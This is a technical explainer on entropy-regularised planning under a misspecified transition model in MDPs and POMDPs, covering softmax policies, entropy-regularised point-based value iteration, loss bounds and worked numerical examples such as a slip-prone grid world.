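# Entropy-Regularised Planning under a Wrong Transition Model: Robustness and Its Cost

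## Planning with a wrong model, and what an entropy bonus changes

Entropy-regularised planning computes how an agent should act when the results of its actions are uncertain. An ordinary planner uses a model of those results to search for the behaviour with the highest expected reward. An entropy-regularised planner adds a second reward that grows with the randomness of the agent's choices, so the behaviour it computes spreads over several actions instead of settling on one. The technique is common in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from reward. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) describes exploration as its usual purpose there.

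Many researchers also credit the bonus with robustness. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the common reasoning that when several actions have similar expected returns, the policy can keep some probability on each of them "rather than committing prematurely". If the model is wrong about one action, the agent is then not relying on that action alone. This argument is incomplete, because the agent will also sometimes take actions that the model correctly rates as worse. Whether the added robustness outweighs the lost return depends on where the model is wrong and how heavily the planner weights randomness.

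### Decisions under a known model

The standard setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step and a table of transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a): the chance that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the current state and action alone fix these chances. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and a stochastic policy gives each action a probability π(a | s). The agent's return is the sum of its rewards, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the later ones:

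return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A planner searches for the policy with the highest expected return by computing two values: V(s), the value of acting optimally from each state s onward, and Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards. In the Bellman equations, Q(s, a) equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, and V(s) equals the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a.

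In the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) proves that for any known model, some optimal policy picks one fixed action in each state. Much of the later argument depends on this result. A policy that randomises in state s earns a weighted average of the Q-values there, and an average cannot exceed its largest term, so randomising can at best match the best fixed action. If an entropy bonus raises the return that an agent actually collects, there must therefore have been an error in the planner's calculation, probably in the model.

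### When the agent cannot see the state

A robot with a poor sensor does not know which state it is in. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, covers this case by adding a set of observations and an observation function O(o | s′, a), the chance of observing o after action a has led to s′. Different states can produce the same observation, so the agent keeps a belief b, a probability distribution over states. It updates the belief in two steps, which *Belief-State Engine* (2026) describes as prediction and then correction. Prediction pushes the old belief through the transition model. Correction reweights the result by how well each state fits the new observation:

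b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sign ∝ means that the agent rescales the numbers so that they sum to one. The belief retains everything in the history that matters for choosing well. As *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) explains, planning in a POMDP is therefore equivalent to planning in an MDP whose states are beliefs. That MDP has a continuum of states even when the original problem has only a few, so practical planners approximate the solution. The usual planners also need the transition and observation models, or at least a simulator of them.

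The belief update uses the transition model, so an error in that model can damage both the plan and the belief. For example, a robot is certain it is in cell A and tries to move to cell B. The slip probability is the chance that a chosen move fails and the agent stays where it is. The robot's model sets it to zero, but the true value is 0.3. A sensor that is right 80% of the time then reports "A". With the correct slip probability, the robot would predict 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B, and the report would raise A to (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63. With the no-slip model, the predicted probability of A is zero and no sensor report can raise it, so the robot remains certain that it is in B.

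*Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (2025) distinguishes a controller that updates its belief with the true model from one that works with a misspecified model. A deployed planner normally works with a misspecified model because it has no better one to update with.

### Nominal model and true model

The nominal model is the one the planner uses to compute its policy. The true model consists of the probabilities that hold when the agent runs that policy. Transition misspecification is a difference between the two models' transition probabilities.

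Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, work out how far such a difference can move the value of a single policy. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are the same in both models, and that in every state the nominal model puts at most a fraction δ of the probability on the wrong next states. The policy's values under the two models then differ by at most

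1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)).

With γ = 0.95, the largest possible return is 20. Under Lobel and Parr's bound, a δ of 0.01 can change the value by up to 3.2, and a δ of 0.1 can change it by up to 13.1. The older bound, the simulation lemma, gives 38 for δ = 0.1, nearly double the largest possible return, because its proof lets the errors of successive steps add up to a probability greater than 1. Lobel and Parr use a two-state example to show that their bound cannot be tightened. In one model, the agent stays forever in a state with reward 1. In the other, it leaves that state with probability δ at each step and receives no reward afterwards.

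An agent that plans on the nominal model can lose at most twice this amount compared with the best policy for the true model. The factor of two arises because the error can both raise the apparent value of the policy the planner picks and lower the apparent value of the best policy. The bound covers every policy, random or not, so by itself it gives no reason to expect the error to affect a random policy less.

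*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), a paper on learning simulators from data, concludes that because such bounds are tight, improvement has to come from a different objective rather than sharper analysis of the gap. A planner can change its objective to account for model error directly. It replaces its single model with an uncertainty set, which contains the models under which the policy should perform well, such as all those within some distance of estimates from data. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines a policy's robust return as its expected return under the worst model in that set. A robust planner looks for the policy with the highest robust return.

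### The entropy bonus and the softmax policy

An entropy bonus also changes the objective, but model error appears nowhere in it. The Shannon entropy of the agent's choice in state s is

H(π) = −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s).

Entropy is zero when the agent always takes the same action, and it reaches its maximum, log K, when the agent chooses evenly among K actions. The planner maximises expected return plus a bonus of λ times the entropy of each choice, discounted at the same rate as the rewards. The weight λ is called the temperature, and expected return plus expected future entropy bonuses is called the soft value.

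Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, give the solution for MDPs. Delecki, Wray and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-regularized Point-based Value Iteration*, use the same form for POMDPs, with the belief b in place of the state. In each state the planner has to find the probabilities that maximise Σₐ π(a)Q(a) + λH(π). At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another must change nothing, so Q(a) − λ log π(a) has to be the same number for every action. Solving for π(a) gives the softmax policy:

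π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σₐ′ exp(Q(s, a′)/λ)

Substituting this back gives the soft value, V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/λ), a smooth approximation to the maximum in the Bellman equation. Grill, Domingues and colleagues (2019) note in *Planning in entropy-regularized Markov decision processes and games* that it differs from the maximum by at most λ log K.

The softmax policy depends only on the gaps between Q-values, divided by the temperature λ. An action that is 0.15 worse than the best gets 22% of the best action's probability at λ = 0.1 and 86% of it at λ = 1. As λ falls to zero, the policy approaches the ordinary optimal one, and as λ grows, it approaches a uniformly random choice among all actions, including disastrous ones. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the ordinary optimal policy unchanged, but it changes the softmax policy in the same way as dividing λ by ten. The effect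 of λ = 1 can therefore range from mild to ruinous, depending on the problem.

The Q-values in the formula are also soft, since they include future entropy bonuses. If k actions in a state are equally good and the rest are far worse, the choice there adds λ log k to the state's soft value. The bonus therefore draws the agent towards states with many acceptable actions, as well as making it vary its choice among them.

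All of these Q-values come from the nominal model, and the softmax preserves their ranking of actions. An action that ranks second under the nominal model can approach the first in probability but never overtake it. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) gives a good reason to keep such an action available, since it may be the best one under a different model in the uncertainty set. Its algorithm, however, also evaluates actions against the worst model in the set and shifts probability accordingly. A plain entropy bonus has no such step, so it keeps the second-ranked action available but cannot make it the most probable.

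### One choice, five temperatures

Whether an entropy bonus is worth having depends on two quantities, which apply to every experiment and theorem on the subject. The gain under mismatch is the extra return the agent earns, compared with the ordinary policy planned on the same nominal model, when the true model differs from the nominal one. The loss under the nominal model is the return the agent gives up, compared with the ordinary optimal policy, when the nominal model is right.

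A single decision can illustrate both. An agent has three options: a short route to a goal, which returns 0.95 under the nominal model; a long route, which returns 0.80 because the reward comes later; and stepping into a failure cell, which returns −1. (The grid world of Delecki and colleagues contains a larger version of this choice.) The short route crosses a plank that holds only while the agent keeps moving. If the agent slips, it stays where it is, the plank gives way and the return is −1. The nominal model has no slips. If the true probability of slipping on the plank is p, the short route is worth 0.95(1 − p) − p = 0.95 − 1.95p, and the other two options keep their values. At p = 0.3, the short route is worth 0.365.

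| λ | Probability of short / long / failure | Return if the model is right | Loss under the nominal model | Return at p = 0.3 | Gain under mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0.950 | 0 | 0.365 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 / 0.18 / 0.00 | 0.923 | 0.027 | 0.444 | 0.079 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 / 0.38 / 0.001 | 0.892 | 0.058 | 0.528 | 0.163 |
| 1 | 0.50 / 0.43 / 0.07 | 0.747 | 0.203 | 0.455 | 0.090 |
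| 10 | 0.36 / 0.35 / 0.29 | 0.326 | 0.624 | 0.118 | −0.247 |

The planner maximises the soft value, not any of these returns. At λ = 1 the soft value is 1.64, higher than the return from any of the three options, and 0.90 of it is entropy.

If the model is right, the return only falls as λ rises. At p = 0.3 it climbs first and then drops. The gain over always taking the short route explains the shape:

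gain = π(long) × (1.95p − 0.15) − π(failure) × 1.95(1 − p)

The first term comes from probability that has moved to the long route, and the second from probability that has moved to the failure cell. At low temperatures, nearly all of the moved probability goes to the long route, because the failure cell's nominal gap of 1.95 is thirteen times the long route's 0.15. As λ rises further, the long route's share stops growing before it reaches one half, while the failure cell's share keeps growing towards a third. The return peaks at about 0.54, near λ = 0.4. Beyond λ ≈ 1.6, the agent does worse than it would with no bonus, even though this is the world where the bonus was supposed to help. The nominal model was wrong about the plank but right about the failure cell, and the softmax reduces the influence of both estimates by the same rule.

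The same formula shows when the entropy bonus cannot help. If p is below 0.15/1.95, or about 0.08, the short route is still the best option even though the nominal model is wrong. Both terms are then negative, and every positive temperature loses. The bonus can help only when the model's error is large enough that the ordinary plan is no longer optimal. Just above the threshold, the gains are small. At p = 0.1, the best temperature, about 0.27, gains 0.016, but the same temperature loses 0.056 if there are no slips.

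The best temperature also changes with p, from about 0.27 at p = 0.1 to about 0.5 at p = 0.5. A planner that knew p could choose the best temperature, but it could also choose the right route directly. So when an experimenter tries many temperatures against the true model and reports the best result, that result is an upper limit on what a planner that doesn't know p would gain.

A low temperature λ at least causes little loss under the nominal model. Müller and Cayci start from the familiar bound on this loss, which is proportional to λ and equals λ log K for a single choice among K actions. They then prove that the loss shrinks much faster as λ falls, roughly as exp(−Δ/λ), where Δ is the smallest gap between a best action and a worse one. They also give a lower bound that matches up to a polynomial factor in 1/λ. In the three-option problem, Δ is 0.15. At λ = 0.3 the linear bound is 0.33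 and the actual loss is 0.058; at λ = 0.02 the actual loss is below 0.0001.

Lowering the temperature shrinks the gain along with the loss, because both come from the probability that the policy puts on the long route. As long as the failure cell's share is negligible, the gain at p = 0.3 is 2.9 times the loss at any temperature. That ratio makes the entropy bonus worthwhile if slips are likely, but not if they are rare.

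### What mixing cannot reach

At p = 0.3 an agent that always took the long route would collect 0.80, well above every entry in the table. Grand-Clément's theorem guarantees that some fixed choice does at least as well as any mixture when the planner has the true probabilities, and here that choice is the long route. The softmax improves on the wrong plan of always taking the short route, but it never gives the long route more probability than the short one, so it can return at most 0.58, the value of an even split.

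A robust planner whose uncertainty set contained every p from 0 to 0.3 would choose the long route outright, with a robust return of 0.80. Its loss under the nominal model would be 0.15, which is less than the loss from the entropy bonus at λ = 1 but more than the loss at λ = 0.3.

A mixture is the best answer in some problems, and Grand-Clément gives a small example. At every second step an agent chooses between two actions. One leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 and the other to a state that gives none, and the uncertainty set contains both ways of assigning them. Always choosing the same action has a robust return of zero, since the worst model makes it the wrong choice every time. Tossing a fair coin guarantees half the maximum, and no other rule that ignores the past guarantees as much. Here the error can affect either action, whereas in the three-option problem a slip can spoil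 only the short route.

Even there, an entropy bonus produces the fair coin only as λ → ∞. If one action is the good one under the nominal model, the softmax policy takes the other with probability 1/(1 + exp(γ/λ)). With γ = 0.9, this probability is 5% at λ = 0.3 and 29% at λ = 1, and the policy guarantees the same share of the maximum return.

An agent with memory can guarantee a higher return than one that randomises at every step, whatever probabilities the latter uses. Grand-Clément's agent randomises once, observes which state it has reached, and then keeps repeating the action if it earned a reward or switches if it did not. With γ = 0.9, this guarantees a return of 4.29 out of a possible 4.74, compared with 2.37 for an agent that keeps randomising.

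## How a planner for partially observed problems uses the entropy bonus

A softmax policy needs a Q-value for every action at every belief the agent may reach, and a POMDP has infinitely many beliefs. In February 2024, Delecki and colleagues published entropy-regularised point-based value iteration (ERPBVI), a planner that approximates these values. It adapts point-based value iteration (PBVI), an older planner without an entropy bonus.

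### Ordinary point-based value iteration

PBVI stores values as alpha vectors. An alpha vector α belongs to a plan, which fixes a first action and a response to each later observation. The vector has one entry per state, and the entry α(s) is the plan's expected return from state s. An agent with belief b therefore expects the plan to return Σₛ b(s)α(s), or α·b for short. If Γ is the set of stored vectors, the value of a belief is that of the best stored plan:

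V(b) = max α·b, over all α in Γ

An exact planner needs too many vectors. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011), in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, show that one exact backup can turn n vectors into |A| × n^|O|, where |A| is the number of actions and |O| the number of observations. With four actions and three observations, a single vector can become 4 after one backup, 256 after two and about 67 million after three. The planner can delete the many useless vectors, but exact planning still appears infeasible beyond a few dozen states.

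PBVI instead works on a finite set of belief points and computes one vector for each. Its backup at a point b has three steps:

1. For each action a and observation o, compute the next belief b′ and find the stored vector with the highest value there. Name it α_{a,o}.
2. For each action, combine these vectors into a new one: α_a(s) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) Σₒ O(o | s′, a) α_{a,o}(s′).
3. Keep the α_a with the highest value at b.

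Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward, and T and O come from the nominal model. The new vector also gives a value at every other belief. That value may be too low, since a different plan might do better there, but it is never too high. To avoid values that are too high from the start, the planner begins with a vector that assumes the smallest possible reward at every step, and the backups then raise it.

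Between rounds of backups, PBVI expands the set of points. It simulates one step from each existing point and adds the resulting belief farthest from the points it already has. Pineau and colleagues bound the error of the finished values by (R_max − R_min) × δ/(1 − γ)², where δ is the largest distance from a reachable belief to its nearest point. With γ = 0.95 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound guarantees an error below 0.1 only if δ is below 0.000125. In their experiments, PBVI often did well with far fewer points than this would require, sometimes fewer than the number of states.

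### What ERPBVI changes

PBVI can throw away the vectors of every action but the best. A softmax policy cannot, because the probability of the best action depends on how far behind the others are. ERPBVI therefore keeps a separate set of vectors Γ_a for each action, and uses log-sum-exp in place of the maximum over actions:

Q_a(b) = max α·b, over all α in Γ_a

V(b) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q_a(b)/λ)

This V is a smooth curve, so no finite set of flat alpha vectors can match it everywhere. ERPBVI approximates it with a tangent at each next belief b′. It takes the best vector at b′ from each action's set and mixes them with the softmax probabilities:

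ᾱ = Σᵢ πᵢ αᵢ, where αᵢ is the best vector for action i and πᵢ is that action's softmax probability at b′

The mixture ᾱ is the gradient of V at b′, so it gives the rate at which the value changes as probability shifts from one state to another. Because V is convex, a tangent never rises above it, and the approximation stays a lower bound. The planner then uses ᾱ in place of α_{a,o} in step 2 of the ordinary backup. It skips step 3 and adds each action's new vector to that action's set.

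A gradient determines the slope of a tangent but not its height. The mixture's value at b′ is Σᵢ πᵢQᵢ(b′), the average Q-value under the softmax policy. The soft value V(b′) is higher by λH(π), the entropy bonus for the choice at b′. Adding λH(π) to every entry of ᾱ corrects the height without changing the slope, because the probabilities in a belief sum to one. The backup in Delecki and colleagues' paper omits this term in both the formulas and the pseudocode.

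After the backups, ERPBVI prunes each action's set of vectors by solving linear programs to find vectors that are not the highest in that set at any belief. It has to prune each set separately because a poor action's vector may be needed for the softmax even if it lies below another action's vectors at every belief.

To run the policy, the agent updates its belief with the nominal model, computes Q_a(b) for each action and draws an action from the softmax policy.

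### One backup in numbers

A robot is in cell A or cell B and gives each a probability of 0.5. It has two actions. "Work" keeps it in its cell and earns −0.5 in A or 1 in B. "Move" takes it to the other cell and earns nothing. The nominal model has no slips, the sensor reading is correct 80% of the time, γ is 0.9 and λ is 0.5. Each action starts with one vector of its immediate rewards in A and B, which is (−0.5, 1) for work and (0, 0) for move. These vectors are lower bounds on the actions' values because the robot can keep moving afterwards and lose nothing.

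Whichever action the robot takes, its predicted belief stays at 0.5 for each cell, and the sensor is equally likely to report either one.

| | Sensor reports A | Sensor reports B |
|---|---|---|
| Next belief (A, B) | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| Q-value of work | −0.20 | 0.70 |
| Q-value of move | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax probability of work | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Value in ordinary PBVI (maximum) | 0 | 0.70 |
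| Average Q-value under the softmax | −0.08 | 0.56 |
| Entropy bonus λH | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Soft value | 0.26 | 0.81 |

The tangent after report B is 0.802 × (−0.5, 1) with 0.249 added to each entry, which gives (−0.152, 1.051). After report A it is (0.136, 0.738). Step 2 turns these into the new vectors. For example, a robot that works in B earns 1 and stays there, and the sensor then reports B with probability 0.8 and A with probability 0.2:

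α_work(B) = 1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 1.051 + 0.2 × 0.738) = 1.89

The full vectors are (−0.43, 1.89) for work and (0.89, 0.07) for move. At the original belief, their values are 0.73 and 0.48, so the softmax policy works with probability 62% and moves with probability 38%. Ordinary PBVI computes values of 0.565 and 0.315 and keeps only the vector for work.

Without the λH term, the two soft values would be 0.47 and 0.22. The gap would still be 0.25, so the policy at this belief wouldn't change. It would change if one action led to beliefs with more acceptable choices than the other did.

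The missing λH term also affects convergence. Averaging Q-values with softmax weights, without adding λH, gives the Boltzmann operator, a known alternative to log-sum-exp. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2016) gives a two-state problem, with γ = 0.98 and a temperature equivalent to λ ≈ 0.06, in which backups with this operator have two fixed points. A learning algorithm that used the operator alternated between them and never settled. Log-sum-exp backups converge to a single fixed point because changing each Q-value by at most ε changes the log-sum-exp by at most ε, and discounting shrinks the difference at every backup. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) nevertheless argues that the Boltzmann operator can have benefits in learning. ERPBVI keeps its old vectors, so its estimates can only rise and should settle even without the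 λH term, but the values they reach could depend on the starting vectors and the order of the backups.

### Planning for one's own randomness

A simpler way to get a random policy is to run an ordinary planner and apply the softmax to its Q-values. But an ordinary planner calculates Q-values as if every later choice will be the best one, when this agent will keep choosing at random. The soft planner's Q-values include the effect of that later randomness.

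For example, suppose an agent chooses between a bridge and a field. On the bridge, one action earns 1 and three others earn −1. In the field, all four actions earn 0.9. With λ = 1 and no discounting, the results are:

| Value the planner gives to each place | Bridge | Field | Chance of choosing the field | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action there, softmax applied afterwards | 1.00 | 0.90 | 48% | 0.65 |
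| Average under the softmax (no λH term) | 0.42 | 0.90 | 62% | 0.72 |
| Soft value | 1.34 | 2.29 | 72% | 0.77 |

The ordinary planner slightly prefers the bridge because it doesn't expect to make mistakes there. The other two planners prefer the field.

The soft value also includes a reward for randomness, which can lead the planner to choose the worse option. If the field's actions earned only 0.3, the bridge would be better even for an agent that behaves randomly on it, with an average return of 0.42. But the field's soft value would be 1.69 and the bridge's 1.34, so the soft planner would choose the field 59% of the time.

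All of this concerns randomness in the agent's choices. If the nominal model has no slips, the soft planner does not expect any.

Delecki and colleagues compared ERPBVI with softmax noise on ordinary PBVI values, but only in experiments on inferring which of two goals another agent is pursuing. In a grid world, they generated 1,000 runs from an ordinary policy that took a random action half the time, and gave each method the first five steps of each run. At low temperatures, ERPBVI's policies identified the goal more accurately. The advantage was larger in a second problem, in which a pedestrian either avoids cars or ignores them. The best plan for a pedestrian who ignores cars is to keep walking, so PBVI gave that goal a very low probability as soon as the pedestrian hesitated.

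The robustness experiments used the deterministic PBVI policy as the baseline, so they cannot show whether a gain came from planning with the entropy bonus or simply from acting at random.

### How much the bonus can cost

The loss under the nominal model has a simple upper bound. Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π under that model, and E(π) its expected discounted entropy. Entropy is at most log|A| per choice, so E(π) lies between 0 and log|A|/(1 − γ). Let π* be the ordinary optimal policy and π_λ the policy with the highest soft value. Then

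J(π*) ≤ J(π*) + λE(π*) ≤ J(π_λ) + λE(π_λ) ≤ J(π_λ) + λ log|A|/(1 − γ).

The first step holds because entropy is never negative, the second because π_λ maximises the soft value, and the third because entropy has a maximum. Hence

loss under the nominal model = J(π*) − J(π_λ) ≤ λ log|A|/(1 − γ).

Müller and Cayci prove a more general version in the same way, for a penalty on the distance from any reference policy. The argument doesn't depend on the number of states, so it also applies to beliefs. The bound holds even though the λH term is missing, provided the backups reach an exact fixed point. A softmax average of the Q-values is at most λ log|A| below the best one, and discounting and summing these shortfalls over all steps gives the same bound.

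In Delecki and colleagues' grid world, which has four actions, a λ of about 0.02 worked well. If γ is assumed to be 0.95, the bound is 0.02 × ln 4 / (1 − 0.95) ≈ 0.55, more than half the reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

The actual loss is usually much smaller than the bound, which assumes that the agent chooses uniformly at random at every step, forever. At a low temperature the agent mostly takes the best action, and episodes eventually end. If every episode ended within ten choices, the same calculation would give a bound of 0.22.

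For a given λ, however, some problems come close to the bound. Suppose an agent can either take a reward of 0.46 and stop, or enter a room it can never leave, where all four actions do nothing. With λ = 0.02 and γ = 0.95, entering the room has a soft value of 0.95 × 0.55 = 0.53, all of it from the entropy bonus. The soft planner enters 97% of the time and loses an average of 0.44 in reward. Without the λH term, the room would be worth nothing and the agent would almost always take the reward.

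Müller and Cayci's exponential bound doesn't help at this temperature, because it multiplies exp(−Δ/λ) by (1/λ)^(log|A|/(1 − γ)), which here is 50^27.7. If the smallest gap Δ between a best action and a worse one is 0.1, the exponential term outweighs this factor only when λ is below about 0.0005. The theorem also requires a finite number of states. Over a continuum of beliefs, the best action usually changes somewhere, and the gap can be arbitrarily small near that change. There is then no positive Δ to set the exponential rate, unless the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs.

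Both bounds apply to exact planners. ERPBVI also has error from using a limited set of belief points, and Delecki and colleagues left the method's theoretical properties to future work.

### Other entropy terms in POMDP planning

"Entropy-regularised" can refer to different objectives in this field. ERPBVI rewards policy entropy, the randomness of the agent's choice of action at a given belief. Other planners include a term for belief entropy, which measures how unsure the agent is about the state, and they usually penalise it so that the agent seeks information. A robot that is certain of its cell and picks one of four actions uniformly at random has a policy entropy of 1.39 nats and a belief entropy of zero.

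A third kind of term uses the entropy of the whole state sequence. Reducing this entropy makes the agent's path easier to predict or reconstruct. It depends on the transition model as well as the policy, since an agent that always takes the same action still follows a random path if it sometimes slips. Work on robust learning also uses a fourth kind, the entropy of the distribution of states the agent visits.

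Delecki and colleagues describe one earlier method that maximises policy entropy subject to constraints on reward, using a controller with finite memory. Such constraints let the designer directly set the acceptable loss under the nominal model, whereas a designer who chooses a temperature has to find out what loss it causes.

### Soft QMDP and the value of information

Park, Shin and Yang (2022), in *Anderson Acceleration for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, had already added policy entropy to a cheaper planner, QMDP. QMDP assumes that the agent will know the state exactly after its next action. It needs only one alpha vector per action, and the observation function disappears from the backup. The soft version replaces the maximum with log-sum-exp:

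α_a(s) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) × λ log Σₐ′ exp(α_a′(s′)/λ)

In the two-cell example, QMDP values the next step at 0.50 before discounting, assuming that the robot will work if it is in B and move if it is in A. PBVI, which allows for the unreliable sensor, gives 0.35. Soft QMDP gives 0.61 and soft PBVI gives 0.53.

QMDP's assumption also gives information no value. Suppose the robot can look around, which reveals its cell and has a reward of −0.1, or wait, which reveals nothing and has a reward of 0. Both actions leave the robot where it is, so QMDP and soft QMDP assign them the same future value and always score looking 0.1 below waiting. ERPBVI accounts for what the robot would learn because its backup uses the updated belief.

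Park and colleagues added entropy to make the problem smoother for Anderson acceleration, not to make the planner robust. Anderson acceleration speeds up repeated calculations by combining several earlier results. On benchmark problems their method needed up to 93% fewer iterations and 52% less computing time than ordinary QMDP, with no loss in policy quality. Their final policy always takes the action with the highest value, so it isn't random. They also prove that the bonus raises the planner's values by at most γλ log|A|/(1 − γ). This bounds the error in the value estimates, not the return the agent loses.

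### Learning without a belief

Later theory has dealt mainly with agents that learn without a model. Such an agent cannot compute a belief, so it relies on another summary of its history, called an agent state, such as its last few observations. In *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*, Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025) add an entropy bonus or a similar regulariser to Q-learning, which estimates Q-values from experience. They prove that the estimates converge if the learning rates shrink suitably and the agent follows a fixed exploration policy that keeps trying every action in every agent state. In a test problem with four hidden states and two observations, 25 runs of 100,000 steps converged to the values the theorem predicts.

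Those Q-values are the solution to an artificial MDP whose states are the agent states. Its transition probabilities depend on how often each hidden state occurred during exploration, so a different exploration policy leads to different Q-values. Sinha and colleagues do not guarantee that the resulting policy is the best for those agent states.

Random policies can also have an advantage that has nothing to do with model error. An example is a three-cell corridor with the goal in the middle, where the two end cells look the same and the agent has no memory. If the agent always moves right, it reaches the goal from the left end but stays stuck at the right end. With a reward of 1 at the goal, γ = 0.9 and a random starting end, its expected return is 0.50. Choosing left or right by coin toss at every step raises this to 0.91. An agent that keeps a correct belief gets 0.95 without any randomness,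 by moving right and then, if it hits the wall, moving left.

An agent that computes its belief with a wrong transition model can get stuck. A robot that is certain it is in one state when it is in another may repeat a useless action indefinitely, while a robot following a random policy would eventually try something else. An entropy bonus could therefore help a POMDP planner with a wrong model in two ways, by spreading its choice among plans and by getting the agent out of situations that its belief misrepresents.

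Sinha and colleagues cite ERPBVI as work on the case where the model is known, but they do not build on it. ERPBVI seems to have no direct successor so far. Delecki and colleagues suggested using it in systems that split a large POMDP into parts and combine the values from each, where policies that commit less to a single action may be easier to merge.

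## A grid world planned without slips and run with them

Delecki and colleagues tested ERPBVI with wrong transition probabilities in one problem, a grid world in which moves sometimes fail. They computed every policy as if moves never failed, then ran the policies with slip probabilities of up to one half.

### The experiment and its result

The agent starts in the bottom-left corner of the grid and tries to reach a goal in the bottom-right corner. It can move in four directions, and if it moves into a wall it stays where it is. The goal gives a reward of 1 and each failure cell a reward of −1, and either one ends the run. A short path to the goal leads through a narrow passage past failure cells, and a longer path goes around them. The agent doesn't see its position. After each move it receives one of three observations, corresponding to normal, goal and failure cells.

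The nominal model has a slip probability of 0. The true slip probability in the tests was 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. Delecki and colleagues computed ERPBVI policies at 30 temperatures from 0.0001 to 100, each about 1.6 times the one before, and compared their returns with that of the deterministic PBVI policy. Their results table gives the largest gain at any temperature:

| True slip probability | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
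|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gain under mismatch | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

These gains are small. Turning a failed run into a successful one raises the return by at most 2, so a gain of 0.09 would require about five more successes per hundred runs. The table omits the loss under the nominal model.

The PBVI policy always tries the narrow passage, while the ERPBVI policy sometimes takes the longer path. Delecki and colleagues report that ERPBVI is less sensitive to the slip probability at λ ≈ 0.02. Low sensitivity alone doesn't show robustness, because an agent that never left its starting cell would get zero return at every slip probability. The robustness claim is supported by ERPBVI's higher return, which they found over a range of temperatures.

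A rough calculation suggests why a temperature near 0.02 might work. The paper does not state the discount factor for this problem, but suppose it is 0.95 and the agent is ten moves from the goal. Its position is then worth 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60. The table below shows how likely the softmax policy is to make each of three kinds of mistake, relative to how likely it is to take the best action. The calculation uses ordinary values and leaves out the effect of later randomness.

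| Mistake | Cost in return | λ = 0.002 | λ = 0.02 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing against a wall (one move lost) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Stepping backwards (two moves lost) | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Stepping into a failure cell | 1.55 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.46 |

At λ = 0.02 the agent often wastes a move but practically never chooses to enter a cell that its model treats as a failure cell. At 0.002 it hardly deviates from the ordinary plan, and at 2 it chooses to enter such cells. The useful range depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 a wasted move reduces the return by only 0.009, and the agent would waste moves as often at λ of about 0.006 as it does here at 0.02. The value 0.02 is therefore specific to this grid and its rewards.

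### How staying in place can lead to failure

A slip in this grid leaves the agent where it was and never pushes it sideways into danger. If the agent could see its position, it would try again, and slips would only delay it.

The cost of the delay is easy to work out. Let x be the factor by which one cell of progress discounts the reward. A move succeeds with probability 1 − p, and otherwise the agent has lost a step and faces the same move again:

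x = γ(1 − p) + γp × x, so x = γ(1 − p)/(1 − γp)

With γ = 0.95, x falls from 0.95 without slips to 0.93 at p = 0.3. A route of n moves is worth xⁿ, so the shorter route is still better at every slip probability below 1. An ordinary policy planned without slips would remain optimal, so an entropy bonus could not improve on it. The gains in this experiment must therefore be related to the agent not seeing where it is.

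The likely explanation is that the agent loses track of its position, though this is an inference from the set-up and Delecki and colleagues did not test it. The agent knows its starting cell, and in the nominal model every move succeeds, so its belief always puts probability 1 on a single cell. After each attempted move, the belief advances by one cell, whether or not the agent has moved. Observations rarely correct the belief because most cells are normal and look the same, so the agent in effect navigates by counting the moves it attempts.

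After n moves without obstacles, the belief is still correct only if none of them slipped, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ:

| True slip probability | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief correct after 4 moves | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Belief correct after 10 moves | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

An agent that has slipped is behind the position it believes it is in, so it turns too early. Suppose it plans to move four cells right and then up into the passage, with failure cells above the rest of the row. After one slip, it has moved only three cells right when it believes it has moved four, so its next move up takes it into a failure cell.

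Pushing into a wall can correct the error. If the agent believes it is against the right-hand wall and pushes right again, its belief stays the same, because the nominal model correctly predicts that the wall will stop it. But if the agent is actually one cell short, the push moves it to the wall and the belief becomes correct. An ordinary planner has no reason to make this extra push, because under the nominal model the agent is already at the wall and the push would waste a move.

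### Which model updates the belief

This explanation assumes that the agent keeps updating its belief with the no-slip model during the tests. Delecki and colleagues do not say whether it did. If the belief updates used the true slip probability instead, the ordinary policy would have much less trouble.

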